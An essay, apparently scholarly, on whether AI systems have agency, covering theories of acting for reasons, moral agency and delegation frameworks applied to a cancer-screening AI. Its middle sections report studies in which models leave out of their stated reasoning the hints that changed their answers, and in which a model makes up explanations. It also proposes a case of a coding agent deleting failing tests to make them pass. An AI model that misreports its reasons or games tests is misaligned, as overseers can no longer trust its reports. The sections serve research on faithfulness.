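These download figures are good evidence that developers are increasingly interested in agents that act, but much weaker evidence of what agents do. Someone may download a tool and never use it, or download it again on every new machine. Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers, and the data leave out private tools and the built-in connections in commercial chatbots. Stein suggests that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

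Stein's counting method could also distort the share of action tools. Stein had download counts for whole servers and treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a calendar server has one tool for reading appointments and four for changing them, each installation adds four uses of action tools and one of a perception tool, even if the agent only reads the calendar.

The figures also do not measure how large the effects are. Editing a text file and transferring cryptocurrency both count as actions, and Stein proposes that later work grade actions by their duration, reversibility and consequences. This will be harder if general-purpose tools continue to spread, because the download record for a browser tool is the same whether an agent uses it to look up train times or to move money.

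## Acting for reasons, endorsement and consciousness

A log of tool calls can show that an agent moved money, but not why. If a payroll clerk and an AI agent each cancel a duplicate payment, the books look the same afterwards. On the standard conception, whether either acted intentionally depends on whether they cancelled the payment for a reason. Dung calls the dimension of acting for reasons "intentionality", and his only examples of beings with even a minimal amount of it are humans and "perhaps intelligent animals".

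The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes two senses of "reason". A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration that the agent believes counts in favour of doing something, and that the agent acts on. A blurred image is a normative reason for a technician to repeat a scan, even if she doesn't notice the blur. If she notices it and repeats the scan because of it, the blur is also her motivating reason. Some causes of behaviour are neither. She may skip a check because she slept badly, but her tiredness doesn't count in favour of skipping it, and she doesn't think it does. There are normative reasons for a payroll program to deduct tax, but it is hard to see how the program could have motivating ones.

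### From desires to reasons

Davidson requires that a desire and a belief cause the action "in the right way", which excludes accidents. Suppose the technician wants to leave her job and believes that dropping an expensive probe would get her fired. The thought makes her so nervous that she drops it. Her desire and belief caused her to drop the probe, but she didn't drop it for a reason.

The payroll program has no separate parts that could serve as a desire and a belief, only rules that turn hours into payments. The coding agent comes closer, because it has an instruction and a lot of information about the files, and both affect what it does.

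Harry Frankfurt set a stricter condition in 1971. As Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) describe his view in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, an autonomous agent must be able to form second-order desires, which are desires about its own desires, and to act on them. The technician may want to rush the last patient to go home, and also want not to be someone who rushes patients. She acts on a motive she endorses if she slows down for the second reason, but on one she rejects if she rushes anyway.

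In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook describes a system trained to maximise watch time that recommends videos to a person. The person also has higher-order goals, such as her health or career, which she chose consciously and reconsiders from time to time. She may watch another video at two in the morning and wish she didn't want to. The system has no attitude towards its own goal. Crook rates the system high for goal-directedness but very low for reflexivity, which means reflecting on one's preferences, goals and reasons.

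A well-known problem with Frankfurt's requirement is that someone who grew up under oppression may approve of her own subservience, and her approval doesn't make her autonomous. Formosa and colleagues think that current AI systems resemble such people because training imposes their values from outside. A coding agent may write that it cares about honest work, but its developers trained it to write such things. Parents and teachers also shape the technician's values, but according to Formosa and colleagues, AI systems differ from people in that they can't revise the values training gave them.

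Dung cites Christine Korsgaard for a requirement about justification, that an agent must represent its reasons as reasons. A dog that wants a walk may fetch its lead, but it presumably doesn't ask whether wanting a walk is a good reason to fetch it. A clerk can notice that she wants to pay a friend first and decide that friendship is no reason to pay anyone early. She might decide this without any view about which desires she would like to have, so Korsgaard's requirement differs from Frankfurt's.

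### Butlin's argument

As Dung presents it, Butlin's argument that model-based reinforcement learning systems already act for reasons runs roughly as follows:

1. The system represents which states are likely to follow from each action.
2. It also represents how valuable those states are.
3. It uses both kinds of information to choose an action.
4. Given the system's goals, the fact that an action leads to a valuable state counts in favour of that action.
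5. The system therefore represents facts that count in favour of its actions, and acts on them. This is what it means to act for reasons.

The first three premises describe how such systems work, so the controversy is about the last two steps. Premise 4 depends on the words "given the system's goals". Given the goal of maximising watch time, the recommender has a reason to show an upsetting video at two in the morning if that keeps the viewer awake. Davidson could accept this, since he ties reasons to whatever the agent wants. On Korsgaard's view, one could still ask whether the goal gives anyone a reason to act.

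Butlin's separate paper, *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defines agency more broadly. It counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents, but not those trained by supervised learning, which uses labelled examples. Both learn to respond selectively to inputs, which is all that the philosopher Fred Dretske required, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to how an output affects later inputs. On this view, the image classifier is not an agent if it learned from labelled scans. A model-free system is an agent, even though it doesn't satisfy premise 1.

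*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) credits even these simpler systems with a kind of intentionality. System 1 is psychologists' name for fast, automatic thinking, and the paper points out that we consider most people capable of intent although they habitually think both fast and slow. It also notes that several processes may inform any human action, while a typical reinforcement learner just looks up what to do. This difference seems important because a technician on autopilot can stop and think when an image looks odd, so her habits are under the control of something else.

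### Dung's reply

Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, which already counts towards Dung's first dimension. If it counted towards intentionality as well, the same ability would raise a system's score twice.

Dung also thinks the argument could count too many things as intentional actions. When you reach for a cup, your brain predicts the results of possible movements and selects one of those movements, but you can't reflect on these calculations or experience them. If calculating outcomes were enough for acting for reasons, such calculations might count as intentional actions. Dung concludes that reasons must belong to the whole agent and not only to some process inside it.

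This is a good objection in the case of people, because a person can lack access to what her brain calculates. It is less clear how it applies to a simple learning system, where there may be nothing besides the calculation. Dung would probably answer that nothing in such a system owns a reason. But Butlin, as Dung acknowledges, grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by "intentional action", so they disagree partly about what to call the ability they both describe.

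Dung proposes two conditions that are together sufficient for intentional agency. The first is having beliefs, and here he adopts an account by Newen and Starzak. The system must hold information separately enough from its motives to combine it with different goals and with other information. The information must have some structure, typically by representing objects and their properties. The system must also be sensitive to new information, group what belongs together and adjust to new evidence. If the technician learns that a cable is loose, she can use that belief to fix the scanner, warn a colleague or explain a bad image. A payroll program that stores "38 hours" can use that figure only in the operations its code specifies.

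The second condition is the ability to reflect on one's reasons as reasons, and to endorse or revise them as a result. The table applies the conditions from both accounts, and its entries are judgements based on the conditions' wording.

| Condition | Payroll program | Coding agent | Human technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represents what its actions lead to (Butlin) | No | Often, as when it predicts that deleting a file will break the program | Yes, when she deliberates |
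| Represents the value of outcomes and chooses accordingly (Butlin) | No | Probably, though its developers need not have built in a separate record of values | Yes, when she deliberates |
| Can use the same information for different goals (Dung) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adjusts its information to new evidence (Dung) | Only if someone enters a correction | Yes, during a task | Yes |
| Reflects on its reasons and revises them (Dung) | No | It writes text that does this, but the text may not govern its behaviour | Yes, some of the time |

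Dung leaves open whether the two conditions are also necessary. If they are, cats and small children probably aren't intentional agents, since it is doubtful that they can assess their own reasons. If the conditions aren't necessary, a system may be able to own its reasons in some simpler way, and a machine might do so too.

Dung deliberately leaves consciousness out of his account. Consciousness is hard to define and study, and any judgement about agency that depended on it would be just as contestable. He also wants agency to explain differences between animals or machines that theories of consciousness don't already explain. So an unconscious being could in principle have the highest score on every dimension, though Dung leaves open whether such a being could exist.

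### Moral agency without a mind

The term "moral agent" usually refers to an agent that others can hold responsible for what it does. In 2004 Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a broader use. They based agency on three criteria: interactivity (the system responds to its environment), autonomy (it can act without constant outside direction) and adaptability (experience can change how it behaves). Formosa and colleagues adopt these criteria as a starting point for their own account. None of the three requires a mental state. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent that meets them is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, whether or not anyone could sensibly blame it.

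The payroll program is loosely interactive, and a timer gives it a little autonomy, but it isn't adaptable, because running it a thousand times doesn't change its rules. The technician meets all three criteria. Whether the coding agent is adaptable depends on the level of abstraction, Floridi and Sanders's term for the set of features an observer chooses to describe. Its user sees it try one approach, fail and change its method, so at that level it adapts. An engineer who sees that the numbers inside the model stay the same throughout may conclude that it doesn't adapt.

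One advantage of this approach is that people can identify the source of a harm without first settling who has a mind, though they can do that without calling the source a moral agent. Brey (2014) proposes the term "moral factor" for any part of an arrangement that has moral implications, and prefers using it to calling artefacts moral agents. The faulty router at Knight Capital was a moral factor in this sense. Brey thinks some future robots may be capable of moral deliberation but will probably still lack important features of human agents.

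Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents. On her view, they lack the mental states needed to intend an action, and their purposes come from the people who design and use them. This describes the payroll program well, but it is less obviously true of a coding agent that takes a step nobody intended. Johnson could reply that the agent's general purpose still came from people. Crook cites Danielle Swanepoel's 2021 work for the view that consciousness is one of the properties that matter for agency.

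Formosa and colleagues draw on Kenneth Himma for the standard view of moral agency, on which a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and must know enough about right and wrong to recognise what morality requires. Himma thinks both depend on consciousness. Consciousness alone isn't enough. A bear that steals food from campers is conscious and acts on purpose, but nobody thinks it deserves moral blame.

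The technician meets both requirements, and the payroll program meets neither. A coding agent can describe what is wrong with deleting a stranger's files and may then leave them alone. On the standard view, this counts as moral deliberation only if the agent is conscious. Formosa and colleagues also suspect that such behaviour may only be sophisticated pattern matching. But they allow that a future system without consciousness might have a limited form of moral agency if it could weigh ethical principles across a rich range of new cases. They doubt that such a system would be a moral patient, meaning something to which others owe moral duties, because they think a moral patient must be able to experience its interests being met or frustrated.

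*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* offers a way to defend blame without settling the question of consciousness. The paper adopts the view that blame depends on the quality of an agent's will, and considers a theory on which intrinsic desires are states of a reward-based learning system. In its example, when a man called Louis is learning to dance and steps back at the right moment, his partner smiles. Her smile strengthens the connection between seeing her step forward and stepping back himself. On this theory, his desire for her smile is a state of the system that strengthens this connection. The theory is hard to apply to a coding agent whose developers trained it by reinforcement learning and then stopped. The reward signal that shaped it no longer operates, so someone who accepts the theory would have to decide whether the agent's desires ended with the training.

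The disagreement also affects research outside moral philosophy. Some information systems researchers apply agency theory, which is about people who act on behalf of others, to AI. The theory assumes that agents have free will and can bear responsibility, and *Rethinking Agency Theory* (Vaezi, 2026) argues that these researchers often overlook this.

### Denying that current AI acts at all

Formosa and colleagues distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency. Basic agency is goal-directed behaviour that responds to the environment, and it doesn't require consciousness. A bacterium has it because it swims towards food and away from danger, and keeps itself alive by adjusting to changes. They argue that current AI systems lack even basic agency because these systems work within preset objectives, have no body engaged with an environment, and respond mechanically to prompts without learning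 as they go.

The last point fits a chat model far better than a coding agent, which acts on its files, finds out what happened and tries something else. The point about preset objectives also seems to count against the bacterium, which didn't choose to value survival. A stronger version of their argument is that the bacterium's goal concerns its own continued existence. If it stops finding food, it dies, while nothing comparable happens to a coding agent that fails to fix a bug. But it isn't obvious why acting should require such a goal, since people often pursue goals that have no bearing on their own survival.

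Their case against autonomous agency is better. An autonomous agent must set, change and rank its own goals, choose among an adequate range of valuable options, and be able to examine the values behind its choices. They take the second requirement from Joseph Raz, who imagines a man stuck in a pit who can decide only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. The man makes choices but doesn't direct his life. A payroll program meets none of these requirements. A coding agent can choose among many ways to fix the bug but usually can't choose whether to work on software. The technician can choose what kind of work she does, even if her day at the clinic leaves her little to decide.

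Some philosophers think that no improvement in behaviour could give an AI system intentional agency. Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, argue that intentional agency depends on giving reasons to other conscious beings who can question them. A sailor who doesn't know why he is hauling a particular rope still acts intentionally, because he can defer to a captain who does. Zhang and Varshney argue that people cannot defer to an AI system in this way, because it lacks consciousness and so takes no real part in the exchange of reasons. On their view, an artist who can say only that "the AI did it" has lost some of his own intentional agency.

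The artist's problem is real whatever we think about machine minds. The rest of the argument assumes, without showing, that AI systems aren't conscious. If a user asks a coding agent why it removed a test, it can give a reason, consider an objection and restore the test. Zhang and Varshney would call this a simulation of giving reasons, and they say the same of a system that models human minds perfectly, so no experiment on behaviour could change their conclusion. Experiments could address the narrower question of whether the reasons an AI system gives are the ones it acted on.

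### Testing a model's stated reasons with hints

Many recent language models write out a chain of thought, or step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If this text contains the model's real reasons, it might be evidence of the reflection that Dung requires. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and checking whether models mentioned the hints that changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, but *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes the 25 per cent figure as the rate for some types of hint.

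Young extended the test to 12 models with published weights. Each model answered 498 questions without help, then answered them again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, that the model had chosen it in a previous conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential when the model switched to the suggested answer, which happened 10,276 times with text hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint.

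The models acknowledged 69.7 per cent of these hints overall, with a range from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Size explained very little of the variation. The type of hint mattered more:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question contained this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
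| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the responses are judged. A second method first looked for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. For the hint about an expert, this method gave 97.3 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4, judging the same responses, gave 53.9 per cent. A model can mention the professor without acknowledging that it relied on him, and the two methods treat such cases differently. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly double Anthropic's. He suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement may explain the difference.

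Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers that a user would see. By a rough keyword count, 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers did. For one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in their answers. That may be too strong, since an answer to a multiple-choice question normally leaves out most of the reasoning behind it. But a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

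*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the test itself because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a colleague's remark makes the technician look at an image again, and she then sees a shadow. Her report mentions the shadow but not the colleague. The remark caused her to look, but the shadow was her motivating reason. Similarly, a hint could prompt a model to consider an answer it had overlooked without being the model's reason for choosing that answer. This is less plausible as the usual explanation in Young's experiment, where every hint pointed to a wrong answer.

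Other evidence suggests that some written reasoning doesn't produce the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work that looked inside models and found that some settle on an answer early but keep writing out reasoning. According to Young, Anthropic found that when training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Training that rewards only the final answer can evidently change what a model does without changing what it writes about it.

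### Looking for introspection inside the model

Elizabeth Anscombe held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. The technician doesn't have to watch her hands to know that she is repeating the scan. Zhang and Varshney use this idea to explain human agency. It also suggests a stricter test for models, which a model would fail if it had to work out its reasons by reading its own earlier text, much as a stranger would.

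*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that tested whether a model can detect changes to its own internal activity. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity inside a model when it processed a particular word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the result back while the model was doing something else. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected "thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own output.

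Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the most favourable injection strength and location. The ordinary Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also asked the model unrelated questions whose right answer was no, to check that the injections didn't simply make it more likely to say yes. These results are good evidence that a model's report can depend on its internal state. Still, the model failed most of the time. When the injected word was "ocean", it once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

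Lindsey told the model in the prompt that half of the trials would contain an injection. This made a wrong "yes" more likely, so the lack of false alarms is substantial evidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses the same wording in its injection trials.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. He forced the model to reply to a sentence with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model answered that it was an accident. When he injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern after the reply didn't have this effect. The model seems to consult some record of what it was about to say, which is roughly what Anscombe's idea suggests looking for.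 But an experimenter can alter that record, and the model's explanation is then false.

### Mistaken explanations in people

People also give sincere explanations that are wrong. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people strongly favoured the one furthest to the right. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

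These results are not good evidence that people are worse than language models at knowing their reasons, because most of the hints given to Young's models were written in the question, whereas nobody had told the shoppers that position might matter. One hint did resemble the arrangement of the stockings, since it moved the suggested answer to the top of the list without adding any text. But it changed few answers, and Young left it out of the main analysis, so there is no good figure to compare with the shoppers' results.

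A 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues is closer to Lindsey's. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On a few trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in about 13 per cent of these trials, or in about a quarter at most, including suspicions they reported later. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected photograph had.

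Lindsey's model usually denied intending the substituted word until he altered its internal activity, whereas Johansson's participants accepted the substituted face without any such interference. But a random word in reply to a sentence is much easier to spot than a swapped face, so the difference doesn't show that the model had better access to its intentions than the participants had to theirs.

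### What this means for endorsement

A language model's misreports of its reasons don't show that it can't act for reasons, because the same standard would rule out the shoppers in the human experiments. If intentional agency required accurate knowledge of every influence on a choice, nobody would have it. More plausibly, people need to know their reasons often enough, and in the cases that matter to them, to be able to correct themselves.

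The comparison doesn't establish that models endorse anything. Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a model may produce false explanations that sound human because it learned from text in which humans explain themselves.

Knowing a motive is also different from endorsing it. A man may realise that he works hard to impress his father and wish that he didn't. A woman may approve of her own generosity without knowing that she learned it from an aunt. The hint experiments are about knowing what influenced an answer, and a model could acknowledge every hint without approving or disapproving of using them. But poor self-knowledge makes endorsement less reliable. If a shopper wrongly thinks she chose the stockings for their quality and approves of choosing that way, she has endorsed a motive she didn't act on.

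Lindsey has some evidence that models can control their internal states, which endorsement would require. When he told models to think about aquariums while copying out an unrelated sentence, their internal representations of aquariums were stronger than when he told them not to. Offering a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect. In both cases, however, the experimenter supplied the standard, whereas Frankfurt's technician slows down because she herself disapproves of rushing.

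A more direct experiment could start with a motive that a coding agent already has, such as getting its tests to pass by any means. Researchers could show it a case in which it deleted a failing test and ask whether getting the tests to pass was a good reason to do so, without suggesting an answer. They would then give it different tasks in which it could again delete a failing test, and see whether it acts differently. A control group would see the same case without the question, since the example alone might change their behaviour. If only the agents that had assessed the reason stopped deleting tests, their assessment would have affected how they acted. That would satisfy much of Dung's second condition, although someone who follows Himma would still want to know whether the agent was conscious.

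## Grading a technician, an imaging system and an AI in cancer screening

A clinic that buys screening software has to decide what the software may do and what its staff will keep doing, even though philosophers haven't settled whether software acts for reasons. Researchers in information systems, the field that studies how organisations use technology, have mostly approached agency through practical decisions like the clinic's.

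Much research on the use of information systems (IS) assumes that a person has a goal and uses software as a passive tool to reach it. In 2021, Baird and Maruping argued in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* that this assumption no longer fits systems they call "agentic", which can take responsibility for tasks with ambiguous requirements and look for the best outcome under uncertainty. They proposed describing the relationship as delegation, either by people to software or by software to people.

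### Delegation in both directions

Svensson and Keller, in *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), give a clear account of the theory. A delegator transfers the rights and responsibilities for a task to a proxy, and either a person or a system can take either role. The transfer depends on three mechanisms:

- Appraisal: one party assesses the other's resources and abilities, often by comparison with its own.
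- Distribution: the rights and responsibilities pass to the proxy, directly or after negotiation, sometimes with rules about how to do the task.
- Coordination: the parties monitor progress and change the rules if necessary.

Managers at a clinic considering an image classifier might appraise it by comparing its labels with those radiologists gave to old images. They might then let it sort new images by urgency but not send anyone home, and check a sample of its labels every month. If it misses several cancers, the next appraisal will be worse and the managers will probably take back some of what they delegated. "Responsibility" in this theory means having the task to do. Svensson and Keller note that a person usually remains accountable for the result.

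Svensson and Keller used the theory to study 17 students in Sweden who had written software with ChatGPT. Delegation went only from student to chatbot, usually as a direct transfer, and the chatbot occasionally asked for more information. We can learn little from this about how people delegate when they have a free choice, because one assignment required ChatGPT and prohibited writing code by hand. The interviewer also taught part of the course. Svensson and Keller analysed only remarks that fitted the theory's categories, so they could not have found much that the theory leaves out.

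Delegation from software to people is less familiar, but a screening AI could do it by labelling the clear images and passing the doubtful ones to a radiologist. Lämmermann (2025), in *Harmony in autonomy*, cites work by Fügener and colleagues which found that people judge their own abilities and the difficulty of a task poorly, and so make poor decisions when working with AI. Systems that decide when to hand a task to a person tend to do better. But Lämmermann points out that doctors keep the right and the responsibility to diagnose because society expects it, even where AI surpasses them at many diagnostic tasks.

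Baird and Maruping distinguish four types of agentic system. The table describes them roughly, with illustrations from a screening clinic.

| Type | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Responds to something it senses with a preset action | A scanner that stops when the patient moves |
| Supervisory | Compares events with a standard or goal and steps in when they diverge | A program that alerts staff when an urgent referral has gone unanswered for a week |
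| Anticipatory | Predicts what somebody will need and acts before they ask | A program that fetches a patient's old scans before her appointment |
| Prescriptive | Recommends a decision or makes it in a person's place | A classifier whose result determines who gets a follow-up test |

The types can overlap. A thermostat seems reflexive because it follows a preset rule, and supervisory because it corrects departures from a set temperature. They also don't form a reliable scale of agency. An image classifier becomes prescriptive when a clinic lets its label decide which patients come back, although the classifier itself hasn't changed. The theory is useful for describing what an organisation has handed over, but less so for describing how the camera, the classifier and their operator differ.

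### Neither equal treatment nor human priority

Dattathrani and De’ try to describe those differences. They reject both theories that treat people and technology symmetrically, such as actor-network theory, and theories that put human agency first. A version of their article appears in Dattathrani's doctoral thesis, *Essays on the Agency of AI* (2022), which argues that neither approach is suited to studying an AI that makes decisions with little human intervention.

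Dattathrani and De’ describe the technician, the camera and the AI in a clinic on the same dimensions of agency to avoid two mistakes. A researcher who treats all three as equal participants misses the difference between recording heat and judging what the heat means, while one who assumes that people are the real agents and everything else is a tool may fail to notice that the AI is making the decision.

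The framework doesn't privilege people merely because they score well on it. It would do so if it gave them a higher score for being human, or if it left out a respect in which software acts better. One might suspect such a bias because its dimensions come from the philosophy of action, which is mostly about people, and software would score better on a list that included speed, consistency and memory.

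Lämmermann cites the article, together with Dung's work, when he writes that information systems now have "equal footing" with people. That may be true of the roles some organisations give these systems. But Dattathrani and De’ do not consider the agency of people and systems equal, since the purpose of their framework is to tell the two apart.

The contents pages of the thesis list four dimensions: rationality, endorsement, freedom and consciousness. Those pages and the abstracts of the thesis and the article do not define the dimensions or give any actor's scores. The thesis's headings give specialised knowledge as an example of a standard for grading rationality, so this dimension presumably concerns how well an actor can use knowledge to decide what to do. The headings also call freedom "freedom-to-choose", which is close to discretion. Endorsement and consciousness probably have roughly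 their usual philosophical meanings.

### The technician, the camera and the classifier

The technician in the article uses a startup's system that combines thermal imaging with an AI algorithm.

Thermalytix is a commercial screening test of the same general kind. According to the World Economic Forum's *AI can make breast cancer screening more accessible and affordable* (2021), it produces a heat map of the breast, which an algorithm analyses for variations in temperature. A trained technician with basic laptop and smartphone skills can perform the test without a clinical background, and radiologists can then concentrate on patients who need further investigation. *Thermalytix® · The Technology*, a page by Niramai, the company behind the test, adds that each patient receives a score from 1 to 5, along with a radiologist's notes. Patients who score 4 or 5 go on to follow-up imaging, and the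 others return for screening in a year or two.

Dattathrani and De’ conclude that AI influences human practices such as screening more than traditional technology does. A test like Thermalytix suggests why. A heat map alone needs a trained person to interpret it. Once an algorithm turns the map into a score, the clinic knows what to do next and can employ someone who could not have read the map. The AI therefore affects both the decision about the patient and who does the work.

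This conclusion depends on what "influence" means. Without the AI, a radiologist might still be able to read the heat maps, but without the camera there would be no heat maps and no screening of this kind. By that test, the camera arguably has more influence. The conclusion is more plausible if influence means shaping what people decide rather than making the activity possible.

Influence also differs from accuracy. The World Economic Forum notes that thermography was introduced as a screening tool in 1956 and is still not widely accepted. A clinic could reorganise all its work around an AI's scores even if the scores were poor, so evidence that AI has changed a practice does not show that the practice has improved.

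The thesis treats an actor's agency separately from its ability to influence practice, which seems right given cases like Knight Capital's router. An image classifier has no efficacy on Dung's scale, but in a clinic where nobody questions its labels, it may largely determine who gets another test.

The next table gives rough ratings for a technician, a thermal camera and a classifier in such a clinic. The ratings are based on the approximate meanings above and do not come from Dattathrani and De.

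| Dimension | Technician | Thermal camera | AI classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality | Can judge whether an image is usable, but may not be able to interpret it | None | High for reading heat maps, very low for anything else |
| Endorsement | Can approve or disapprove of her reasons for following a result | None | None |
| Freedom | Some, within the clinic's procedures | None | Very little, since its training fixes how it labels an image |
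| Consciousness | Yes | No | Very probably not |

The technician scores higher than the classifier on three dimensions, but someone has to choose a standard for rationality before the two can be compared on it. The classifier may well rank higher if the standard is knowledge of heat patterns, but the technician ranks far higher if it is breadth of knowledge, because she also knows what to do when a patient feels faint or the camera breaks.

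The technician's freedom is also hard to grade because she may never question the AI's result, even if the clinic allows her to. *Redefining intelligence*, a study of algorithms in public healthcare, cites research from predictive policing and criminal justice in which people who supervised algorithms often failed to scrutinise them and rarely exercised their own judgement, partly because the algorithms were too complex to follow. The technician has even less basis for questioning a result if she can't read a heat map. A researcher would grade her freedom as moderate from the clinic's rule book, but perhaps as close to zero after watching her work.

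Dattathrani and De’ present the case as an illustration, and it covers only one technician's work with one startup's system. The researchers both chose the dimensions and rated each actor on them. According to the thesis, some ratings were deliberately left blank because they were not of interest to the study. The case can show that the dimensions capture differences that people in a clinic would recognise, but not that these are the right dimensions or that AI generally influences practice more than traditional technology does.

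### Turning interviews into numbers

The second essay of Dattathrani's thesis proposes a method for deriving degrees of agency from interviews, based on fuzzy sets. In an ordinary set, something is either a member or not. In a fuzzy set, it can have any degree of membership from 0 (fully outside) to 1 (fully inside), with 0.5 meaning it is no more in than out.

If a technician has a membership of 0.75 in the set of people with specialised knowledge, she has a good deal of such knowledge but less than full membership requires. The 0.75 is not the probability that she has it.

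Researchers already had ways to convert answers on a questionnaire scale into fuzzy membership. Interviews are harder because nobody has answered on a scale. The thesis's method goes roughly as follows:

1. The researcher sorts what people said into themes and places them under a dimension. The thesis calls these smaller items attributes.
2. The researcher gives each attribute a membership value by hand, using an outside standard such as specialised knowledge.
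3. A language-processing program scores how similar the attributes are to one another in meaning.
4. The researcher compares each similarity score with the median and marks it as most similar, least similar or ambiguous.
5. These marks lead to a second set of membership values, and the researcher resolves any mismatches with the first set.
6. The researcher combines the attribute values into a degree for the dimension, and the dimensions into an overall degree of agency.

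Here is a small invented example, with simplified rules. It concerns rationality, and the researcher has assigned these values by hand:

| Attribute | Actor | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| A. Reads heat maps for signs of cancer | Radiologist | 1 |
| B. Finds heat patterns that may indicate cancer | AI classifier | 0.5 |
| C. Recognises a blurred heat map and retakes it | Technician | 0.5 |
| D. Positions the patient in front of the camera | Technician | 0.25 |

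Suppose the program gives these similarity scores to the six pairs: A and B 0.80, C and D 0.50, B and C 0.45, A and C 0.40, B and D 0.35, A and D 0.30. The median is 0.425. If the researcher treats scores within 0.1 of the median as ambiguous, only two pairs fall outside that range. A and B are the most similar, at 0.375 above the median, and A and D are the least similar, at 0.125 below it.

The values for A and D are far apart, as expected. But A and B have values of 1 and 0.5 although the program found them very similar, so the researcher goes back to the interviews. She decides that the classifier recognizes heat patterns well but has no information about the patient's history, and raises its value to 0.75.

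The technician's two attributes average 0.375. If the researcher instead took the lower value, as fuzzy logic often does when a case has to meet every condition, she would score 0.25. Oddly, averaging gives her a lower score because she can position patients as well as retake blurred images. If she had only retaken blurred images, she would have scored 0.5.

The similarity scores are useful for catching careless coding. A researcher who gives two nearly identical attributes very different values should at least be able to explain why. But two sentences can be similar because they share a topic, even when they describe very different abilities. "She can interpret the image" and "she cannot interpret the image" differ only by "not", and a similarity program may well score them as close.

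The program's values aren't independent of the researcher's either. Both sets start from attributes the researcher wrote, and the researcher settles the mismatches. If everyone in a clinic habitually says the AI "decides", that word will affect both sets. Agreement between them shows that the coding is consistent, but it doesn't establish that the numbers measure agency.

As further precautions, Dattathrani tried the method on material from an existing study by Iannacci and Cornford, and compared the manual and algorithmic values for rationality and endorsement in the thesis's appendices. Dattathrani also used machine learning to check whether existing theory had influenced the manual codes, and discarded some of the resulting clusters because they made no theoretical sense. That may have been reasonable, but it meant using theory to judge the results of a check for theory's influence. A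 simpler test would be to have several researchers score the same interviews without knowing the first scores, and see how far they agree.

### AI as a tool and AI as a decision-maker

The third essay compares cancer screening with a stroke treatment protocol that uses Rapid AI, software that analyses brain scans. It examines the work of neurologists, among others. The thesis contrasts AI as a tool with AI as a decision-maker and relates differences in ethical concerns to each actor's degree of agency.

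Presumably Rapid AI is the tool, because a neurologist can check its result against the scan. The screening AI would then be the decision-maker, because a technician without clinical training largely has to accept its result. If so, the role depends as much on who uses the software as on the software itself. A clinic could turn the screening AI into a tool by giving it to an experienced radiologist.

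In the invented example, the classifier's rationality was 0.75, which is 0.375 more than the technician's and 0.25 less than the radiologist's. It would probably have much more influence on decisions when paired with the technician than with the radiologist. This is a good reason to study the gaps between actors as well as their individual scores.

The two cases differ in too many ways to show that the AI's role caused the difference in ethical concerns. Stroke is an emergency, while most people who are screened have no symptoms. The software, the staff and the organisations differ too. A stronger study would give the same screening AI to technicians in some clinics and radiologists in others, and compare how often each group disagreed with it.

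The thesis also relates degrees of moral responsibility to freedom-to-choose and endorsement. On one reading, a neurologist who examines a scan and agrees with the software bears a lot of responsibility for the diagnosis, while a technician who must follow the AI's result but privately doubts it bears much less. The AI endorses nothing, so it can't bear the responsibility that the technician lacks.

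*Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* assigns moral responsibility to the people who design a system and delegate to it, and holds that the system can exercise delegated authority without becoming a moral agent. This fits the technician's case, since the managers decided to pair an AI with a person who couldn't check it. The technician's score still helps determine her share of the responsibility.

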